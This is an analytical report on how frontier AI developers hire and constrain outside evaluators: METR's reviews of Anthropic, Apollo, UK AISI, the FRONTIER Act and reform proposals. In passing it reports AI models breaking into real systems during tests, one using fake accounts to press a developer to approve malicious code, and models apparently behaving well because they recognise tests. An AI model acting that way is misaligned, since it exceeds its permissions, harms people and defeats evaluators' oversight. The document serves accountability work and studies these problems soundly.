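Narrow accreditation seems worth having now for ordinary applications, because a chatbot's mistakes are usually limited and its owner can fix them. Frontier models are a harder case, because the two evaluators in the hacking example could both deserve accreditation and the developer would still get the result it wanted by choosing between them. Before a law relies on accredited or licensed evaluators, as some US bills would, someone should at least set a minimum number of attempts and a minimum computing budget for each kind of test.

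## How frontier AI developers hire outside evaluators today

AI developers already bring in outside evaluators to assess frontier models. The developer chooses the evaluator and negotiates the terms. Some evaluators charge for the work, while others rely on donations or public funding. Nobody accredits them, and no authority routinely checks their findings.

### METR's move into Anthropic's offices

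METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 35 employees. It still tests models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but much of its recent work is closer to peer review. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from its models is low, and METR reviews their arguments and evidence.

Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and judged the cuts against four criteria. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they use internally, and approved the non-public information that METR disclosed.

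METR takes no cash from AI developers for its services, as even a harsh critic accepts (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

The arrangement with Anthropic became much closer in October 2026, when the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees now have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can make them remove certain sensitive information.

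### The October 2026 review

Five days after that announcement, METR published a review conducted under the old terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the part of Anthropic's August report that covers misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developer did not intend. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight".

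Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. Among them are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If a model is misaligned only in certain situations, Anthropic expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most catastrophes. The remaining claims cover misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, misalignment that someone deliberately engineers, and whether the company has considered the right dangers. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, but because Claude is Anthropic's own model, this is hardly an outside review.

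METR's best guess was that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion and that the risk as of July 2026 was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on their alignment training or the safeguards around them. That reasoning may not hold for later models, which are meant to be more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

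The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples remain private, so readers of the public report can learn only from METR that it gives too good an impression of the monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording, and did not change its conclusions.

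### More access and less published evidence

On 5 November METR published two further assessments, under the terms that let Anthropic make redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

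The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

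*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what the private material added. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. In the internal version, it gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but made a very close call sound settled. An evaluator without the private version could not have pointed this out.

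Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it was published without redactions, probably because the reviewers had seen less confidential information. The assessment that gave METR much more access was published without most of its best evidence. As evaluators see more confidential information, the public may have to take more of their findings on trust.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay that draws on METR's work, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from each other's safety practices, and outside scientists could form their own views and judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra concedes that METR's own practice falls somewhat short. Its August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company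 that hosts AI models, described the method but left out the prompts and code, so readers could follow the reasoning but not rerun the analysis to check it.

### What a critical review is worth as evidence

METR's blunt October review is some evidence of its independence. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably not have volunteered that the company's monitoring was worse than it looked, and Anthropic could have stopped publication.

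METR (2026) had been at least as blunt in its May review of Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed only because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests.

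Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to reflect them. METR published both versions of the review and told readers to prefer the original, which assessed the report as METR had first received it. Publishing both left a record of what the developer got wrong and when it agreed to fix it. In the CMVP, by contrast, laboratories and vendors fix faults before the report is submitted, so outsiders never learn what was wrong.

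However, Anthropic could veto these reviews, so we see only the ones it allowed, and the criticism in them doesn't show that it would have allowed every criticism. METR also accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk in its first review in October 2025, and again in May, October and November 2026. It may have been right each time, but criticising a company's reasoning while endorsing its conclusion harms the company much less than saying that a model is too dangerous to use.

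None of these reviews was clearly an obstacle to something Anthropic wanted to do. The October review came out about three months after the date Anthropic's claim covered. We will know more about METR's independence, and about Anthropic's tolerance of it, when an evaluator concludes shortly before a launch that the risk is high.

Outside review can also help before the reviewer writes anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and reported three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth case in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search that followed, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.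 Without outside review, "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence put it in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

### Dependence without a fee

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges thinks the comparison is absurd. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Anthropic also has thousands of employees, while six people would be about a sixth of METR's staff.

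Gyges also argues that refusing cash does not make METR financially independent, because it accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. This objection seems weaker when METR uses the tokens to test the developer's own model. Encryption vendors also give laboratories the product they want tested, and people don't usually call that a payment. Tokens that support METR's other research are more like a donation, and losing them could set that research back.

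METR's recent income includes $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That program's money came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. It isn't obvious whether such donors would want METR to favour Anthropic. They fund this work because they worry about AI, but they also stand to gain if Anthropic prospers.

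METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Moore and colleagues think this kind of closeness biases people without their noticing, and six people who spend their days in Anthropic's offices will presumably grow closer to the company.

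A developer's strongest leverage over METR is probably control over access. METR largely studies frontier models and the companies that build them, and there are only a handful of these companies. A testing laboratory that loses a vendor loses some income and can look for another vendor. If METR lost access to Anthropic, it would lose a large part of what it studies, and donations could not make up for that.

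Anthropic's written criteria are fairly strict. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The Italian accreditor ACCREDIA, by comparison, lets a laboratory earn much of its revenue from one customer if the laboratory manages the risk. But Anthropic applies its criteria to evaluators it has picked, and a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment, depends on the company operationally to some extent.

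In Tech Policy Press, supporters of a shared AI Assessment Fund call philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient, and propose that frontier developers pay into the fund instead. It would resemble Gujarat's central fund, except that the developers' own association would help set it up.

### Apollo, Accenture and the government institutes

Apollo Research, a British organisation, tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden aims. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model deceived at a low rate, but Apollo warned that it might have been behaving well because it recognised the tests. To its credit, Anthropic included the warning in its system card, the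 document a developer publishes alongside a new model, but the developer chooses which findings appear there. It is harder to establish whether Apollo charges for such work, and how much.

Accenture, the consulting company, is one of Anthropic's commercial evaluators. Anthropic presumably pays it, but Accenture has revenue of around $70 billion a year and could easily do without the fee. In the model of Mathis and colleagues, a rater with such a broad business stays honest. But in December 2025 the two companies announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude to help other businesses adopt it. A damaging evaluation could therefore hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell. Limiting only the evaluation fee would not address this conflict of interest.

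Commercial partners can also make mistakes that independence rules would not prevent. A single evaluation partner built the tests in which Claude broke into real systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so a developer has no fee to withhold. UK AISI has published unflattering findings, including an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they publicly disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation. An evaluator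 that depended on Anthropic's fees might have found it harder to contest the company's explanation.

In August 2024, the American institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. NIST has also started a program that evaluates models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hiding the questions from developers prevents them from training a model on the answers.

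| Evaluator | Who pays | Access and time | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2026 review | No cash from Anthropic | Internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR, under the new terms | No cash from Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | METR, subject to redactions |
| Apollo Research | Unclear | Under a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's system card carried the findings |
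| Accenture | Presumably Anthropic | Embedded in the company | Unclear |
| UK AISI | British government | Under a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Publishes its own findings |
| CAISI | US government | Before and after release, under the 2024 agreements | Unclear |

In each case the developer chooses which evaluators get access and, as far as the public terms show, can decline to renew it. A publicly funded government institute doesn't depend on the developer for money, but one that relies on voluntary access still has a reason to keep the developer's goodwill.

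### How thin access limits an honest evaluator

Even an impartial evaluator can miss a danger if the developer limits what it can see. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combine these into three levels of evaluator access.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information it receives | When it might suit |
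|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the output | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internal signals and train the model further on its own data | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | Decisions about release that depend on the result |

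With black-box access, an evaluator may not be able to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or is refusing to use it. If a safety filter blocks the answer, the test measures the filter rather than the model's ability. A developer can help by providing a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, or by showing the evaluator the model's written reasoning. If the developer provides only the public product, finding no dangerous ability is weak evidence about what someone who got around the safeguards could do.

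Prompting is also an inefficient way to look for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, and an evaluator can complete 100 runs a day. The evaluator has a 39 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in five working days, and an 86 per cent chance in 20. Grey-box access can shorten the search, because the evaluator can read the probability the model gives to a particular answer instead of waiting for that answer to appear.

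Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. These evaluators reuse existing tests because they have no time to design new ones or rerun those that went wrong. Deeper access cannot fully make up for the lack of time, because evaluators also need more time to use a model's internals.

Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Someone with grey-box access might work out the model's size, and an evaluator that serves several companies could accidentally carry trade secrets between them. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or bringing the evaluators on site, as Anthropic has with METR.

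An easier remedy is for the developer to vouch for what the evaluator can't see. For one evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR that the evaluation's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is useful because a developer caught making a false one would be embarrassed, but the evaluator still has to trust the company it is testing.

When the developer sets the terms of access, it doesn't need a lenient evaluator to get a mild report. It can hire a strict one and allow it five days. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, makes the further point in EconoTimes that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. (Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

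### The rules that exist

AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. It requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics under test but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify which kind of access each test needs. An evaluator could cite the standard in a negotiation, but a developer could agree to it and still argue that prompting alone was enough.

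The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of AI developers, describes how its member firms use third-party assessments to confirm their own results, add independent methods and bring in expertise they lack. The assessors may examine what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Members use these assessments "where appropriate", and the developer judges what is appropriate. The report describes members' practice, and that phrase would not oblige a member to hire an evaluator it would rather avoid.

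Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose very large-scale risks, signatories agree that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test the model. They must give the evaluators appropriate access, information and time, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic gave Apollo and UK AISI less than a quarter of that time to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

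Twenty days also has a problem, because the developer may still be changing the model during that period and may release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

A signatory may go without outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, another model that has already gone through the Code's risk assessment. It may also do so if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

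Both exemptions are reasonable, because retesting every small update would waste scarce expertise and a developer can't hire an evaluator if none is available. But the developer is the first to judge whether its new model is similar enough to the old one to skip retesting. And because so few organisations can do this work, a developer might honestly fail to find one, particularly if it offers terms that a careful evaluator would refuse.

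### The same four questions for AI and encryption

An AI developer negotiates how much access its outside evaluators get, whereas an encryption vendor must give its laboratory the source code to get a certificate. The AI developer also largely writes the standard for its own risk reports. Anthropic's August report lists changes since the previous report to its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for those changes, but an encryption vendor can't change the requirements its own module must meet.

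Nobody routinely reviews AI evaluators' reports the way government reviewers check laboratories' reports in the CMVP. If an evaluator overlooks something, another evaluator or a journalist may notice it, or the model may do harm. Two evaluators can also get different results because they use different methods, so a disagreement between them would not necessarily show that one was careless.

Suspending an evaluator, the most serious penalty, is hard when there are so few of them. The CMVP could suspend one laboratory and still have others, but if METR lost its standing, few organisations could take over its work inside Anthropic.

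One clear advantage of current AI practice over the CMVP is that METR's criticism of Anthropic is public. This may be partly because so little depends on the result. An encryption vendor can lose a market if its laboratory is strict, but Anthropic could publish a report that METR considered far from adequate and keep selling its models. It therefore had little reason to look for a more lenient evaluator or to use its veto. If a law made release depend on an evaluator's approval, Anthropic would have much more to lose from hiring METR.

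## Bills and proposals for licensed AI evaluators

The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, would require outside evaluation for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Some evaluators would need a government licence, but the developer would still hire them.

### Two outside assessors

The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A "large" developer has also earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years. A "very large" one has earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

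Every large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined roughly as the risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Once a year, the developer would hire a third party to audit whether it had followed its framework. The auditor would need relevant experience but no licence. Because the audit would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework, a company could pass with an undemanding one, although the government would set minimum requirements.

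A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by an Under Secretary of Commerce. The IVO would have the harder job of deciding whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could easily weigh the benefits differently, so a developer would have an incentive to find out which one gives them more weight before hiring one.

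### How the bill restrains a friendly assessor

A developer and its compliance auditor are not allowed to hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't address the auditor's hope of being hired again, which is the main source of leniency in the economic models.

They also don't apply to IVOs. The bill leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary must issue within 180 days of enactment. The regulations must require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their own staff for conflicts. An applicant must also demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which may be difficult for a firm whose clients are the largest companies in that industry. The bill does not state who pays the IVO, though a company that retains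 one would normally pay it. The regulations could perhaps also limit how much of an IVO's income comes from one client.

The reporting rules are stronger. An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have no veto like the one Anthropic had over METR's October review. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a copy of the report, with a justification for any redactions, which officials could challenge.

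The IVO must also describe any limits on its access, and a developer that refused reasonable access could be liable for up to $1 million a day. These provisions partly address the concern that a company could hire a strict evaluator and then show it very little.

However, the text does not prohibit an IVO from discussing a draft report with the developer before submitting it. The two could settle an embarrassing finding in private, as laboratories and vendors do in the CMVP.

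The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. These repeat assessments would be backchecks, which Gujarat used in its experiment but omitted from its permanent system. The value of this power would depend on how officials used it. They could direct a licensed IVO to do the assessment, or they could direct the developer to obtain one, and the developer would then presumably choose the assessor again. The bill does not set a minimum number of repeats or require a different IVO to do them.

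The heaviest penalty for an IVO would be losing its licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out.

This is much stricter than the CMVP's penalty points, because one failure is enough, even if it was an honest mistake. It would make IVOs more careful but also encourage them to protect themselves by reporting every conceivable weakness. A report with 80 recommendations might be harder to act on than one with five. If only two or three IVOs existed, officials might also be slow to conclude that one of them had failed.

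### Immunity from lawsuits

The bill would protect a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. People could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO deliberately concealed a weakness and a cyberattack then did $2 billion of damage without hurting anyone, the owners of the damaged property could not sue the IVO.

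The bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations, but its fines apply only to developers. An IVO that broke this rule would risk little beyond losing its licence, though federal criminal law on false statements to the government would presumably still apply.

To illustrate the effect on an IVO's incentives, the table uses invented figures. Suppose the IVO expects $20 million in future profit, including $12 million from a developer that will leave if the IVO reports a serious weakness. The last column shows how likely detection must be before reporting the weakness becomes more profitable than hiding it.

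| What the IVO loses if caught | Total loss | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Future profit only | $20 million | 60% |
| Future profit and $4 million of its own capital | $24 million | 50% |
| Future profit and $40 million in damages it can afford to pay | $60 million | 20% |

Liability would therefore help a good deal if the IVO could pay the damages. The best argument for immunity is that a small evaluator could not. No court could collect $1 billion from a firm with $4 million, and few small firms would apply for a licence if one disaster could bankrupt them even when they had done nothing wrong. But the bill grants more immunity than this argument justifies. Congress could keep immunity for honest mistakes and make IVOs liable, up to a fixed sum, for gross negligence.

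### What follows a bad report

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 14 days after a critical report to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO would then have a week to give its opinion on whether that is adequate. The Act would fine a developer for skipping these steps but not for rejecting the advice, although regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

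If the IVO believed that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, followed by renewable periods of 90 days. A company that ignored the order would face fines of up to $10 million a day. Gujarat's experience suggests that evaluations would achieve little without a power like this. But the power also gives a developer a much stronger reason to avoid an IVO that is quick to conclude that a catastrophe is imminent.

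Each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods. This could lead to better tests, but developers could also hire the IVO whose tests their models were most likely to pass. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments, which could limit how much the tests differ.

The text contains no rule about changing IVOs. When a US public company changes its financial auditor, it must disclose the change and certain recent disagreements with that auditor. A similar rule would make laboratory shopping by AI developers easier to spot, at almost no cost.

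### The bill's prospects and the state laws

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. Eleven other AI bills or related measures cleared committee over the summer and may have moved faster, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

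The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. Democratic leaders have called for AI legislation, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may be unreceptive.

Several states have passed laws or introduced bills. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys them as of October 2026.

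| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo assessment? | Who approves the assessors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Not specified |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | No, it is a voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five IVOs |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency |
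| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | No | Auditors must register with the state |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law since April 2026 | No, it commissions a study of IVOs | Not applicable |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | No | Attorney General |

Illinois is the only one of these states to require audits. Its auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier AI companies, but the law does not designate a body to check this. The independence requirement will be stricter if an audit fee counts as financial dependence.

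In Connecticut, a company whose system passes an IVO's assessment can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This should encourage companies to volunteer for assessment, but it also makes a lenient assessment more valuable to them, because the result could help in court even if their customers had never heard of the IVO.

California's SB 813 is narrower in its final form than in a January 2026 version, which would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework, so no developer has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). His office says IVOs must have appropriate expertise and remain independent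 of the companies they assess.

The companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards had settled.

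The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk, so Illinois would probably lose its audit requirement. California's laws might survive, because they regulate the assessors and don't require developers to use them.

### What AI developers propose

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), an essay on legislation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

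The power to block training is the most important of these for evaluation, because it would let someone act on a bad result. But under Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, each developer would still hire at least one qualified independent evaluator itself.

Anthropic also circulated a draft bill in October. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, with thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They object that this lets developers decide which harms evaluators look for and leaves out smaller, more common ones.

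OpenAI published a framework shortly before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that OpenAI's framework describes the preemption of state law in far more detail than the methods, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depends. This is a fair complaint about much of the debate, because it is easier to write that an evaluator must be independent than to set up an institution that would keep it independent.

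### The case for competing verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue for a market in private regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licences of those that get poor results. This could draw on technical talent that governments struggle to recruit, and allow methods to change faster than an agency can change its rules.

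Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary arrangement in which a developer certified by an authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Fathom, the nonprofit that was the source of SB 813, has promoted independent verification organisations (IVOs) to legislators. It reports that 67 per cent of Americans have a positive impression of the idea, though most of them had presumably not thought about who would hire the IVO.

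These proposals have a substantive answer to the concern that verifiers will compete to be lenient. A verifier needs a licence as well as clients, and if the government judges it by results, being lenient puts that licence at risk. But results are weak evidence of a verifier's strictness when the outcome to avoid is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a lax verifier has three clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. There is a 74 per cent chance that nothing will have happened after ten years, in which case its record would look as good as a strict verifier's.

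The government would therefore have to judge the testing itself, by repeating some of it or examining how the verifier did it. Private regulators were meant to make up for the government's lack of expertise, but these checks would require much of that same expertise. The proposal could still work, because checking would take fewer experts than testing everything.

Critics say developers would be hiring their own referees. Kalkar and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for a top rating even though the agencies had official recognition and reputations to protect. Rewards such as Ball's legal protection would increase this risk, and Connecticut's could too.

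### Assigned evaluators and a common fund

Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, developers would still pay for evaluations but would not choose the evaluator. One body would decide which IVOs were qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would collect fees from developers, assign an IVO to each job and pay it.

IVOs would bid for a job by submitting a plan of what they would test and how. The administrator would discard technically inadequate plans before comparing costs, then choose among the rest by rotation or competition. A developer could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. Payment would depend on completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

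Under this plan, an IVO would need to please the administrator instead of the developer. An administrator who disliked controversy or delay might favour IVOs that caused neither. Kalkar and colleagues propose published rules and a committee with fixed terms, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

The law would require companies to pay into the fund in advance, on a sliding scale based on the work involved. A voluntary fund depends on its donors. For example, Meta put $130 million over six years into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

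Two of the precedents Kalkar and colleagues offer support their plan less than they may seem to. US public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, but they generally arrange and pay for the trials themselves. In both cases, the pooled fees fund a review of evidence that the company under examination has paid for. The Gujarat pollution audit experiment is a closer precedent because a central pool paid the auditors.

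These examples suggest a smaller reform that may achieve much of the benefit. Developers could keep hiring IVOs while a compulsory fund paid for independent backchecks. The proposal by Kalkar and colleagues includes a similar reserve for repeat evaluations and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

In another intermediate arrangement, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to be reviewed by an outside "skilled person", and can appoint the reviewer itself at the firm's expense. An AI regulator could similarly let developers choose their routine evaluator but appoint one itself when it had doubts.

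A developer that can't choose its evaluator could still withhold information from it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator settle disputes over access, and that IVOs be allowed to return a finding of insufficient evidence. A company that withheld its records would then not pass, which seems a simple and useful rule no matter who chooses the evaluator.

All four of them work for organisations concerned with AI evaluation, which might benefit from a compulsory fund that also paid for training and new methods. That is a reason to examine the proposed budget carefully, but it hardly affects the argument about incentives.

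### Limits on income and mandatory rotation

A simpler rule would limit how much of an evaluator's income could come from one developer, so that the evaluator could afford to lose any client. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm's independence is considered threatened if one listed audit client provides more than 15 per cent of its total fees for two years in a row.

A cap on the share of income from any one client is hard to meet when there are few clients. A firm limited to 15 per cent would need at least seven. If six companies met the FRONTIER Act's definition of a very large developer and each retained one IVO, no IVO could stay under that limit by working only for them. Even with a limit of 25 per cent, the six could support only one specialist firm, with four equal clients, and the other two developers would have to use the same firm or look elsewhere.

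Supporters of a limit can reply that evaluators should have other business anyway. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to assess how banks, schools and other organisations use AI, as well as the underlying models, which would give these evaluators many more clients. But a limit would have to count all income that depends on a developer, including what a consultancy such as Accenture earns by helping other companies adopt Claude.

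Rotation makes a developer change its evaluator every few years. An evaluator that must leave soon has less future income to protect, and knows that a successor may find what it overlooked. But each new team must learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and may be less sceptical, as in the simulations of financial auditing. If the developer chooses every successor, it can also replace one friendly evaluator with another.

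Overlapping terms would help with some of this. The incoming evaluator could repeat a sample of the outgoing one's tests while both still had access, which would pass on knowledge and check the earlier results. But if only two or three evaluators were qualified, they would expect to take turns checking each other's work and might prefer not to embarrass each other.

### Insurance

A law could require developers to insure against the harm their models cause. The insurer would then lose money if an evaluator overlooked a danger, so it would have good reason to hire a strict one.

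Suppose a developer must carry $500 million of cover. A 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay the full amount would cost the insurer an average of $5 million a year, and a 3 per cent chance would cost it $15 million. An insurer that cannot tell these two cases apart could undercharge by $10 million a year, so it would gladly pay $1 million for an evaluation that distinguished them.

Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for electrical and fire safety, is a precedent. It began in Chicago in the 1890s with support from fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building, but it later came to rely on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested.

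Insurance works best when accidents are frequent enough for insurers to estimate the odds and small enough for them to cover, and AI catastrophes would be neither. An insurer with $500 million at stake would pay the same amount whether a disaster cost $500 million or $500 billion, so it would have no more financial reason to prevent the larger one. It might do more to prevent common fraud than the worst outcomes.

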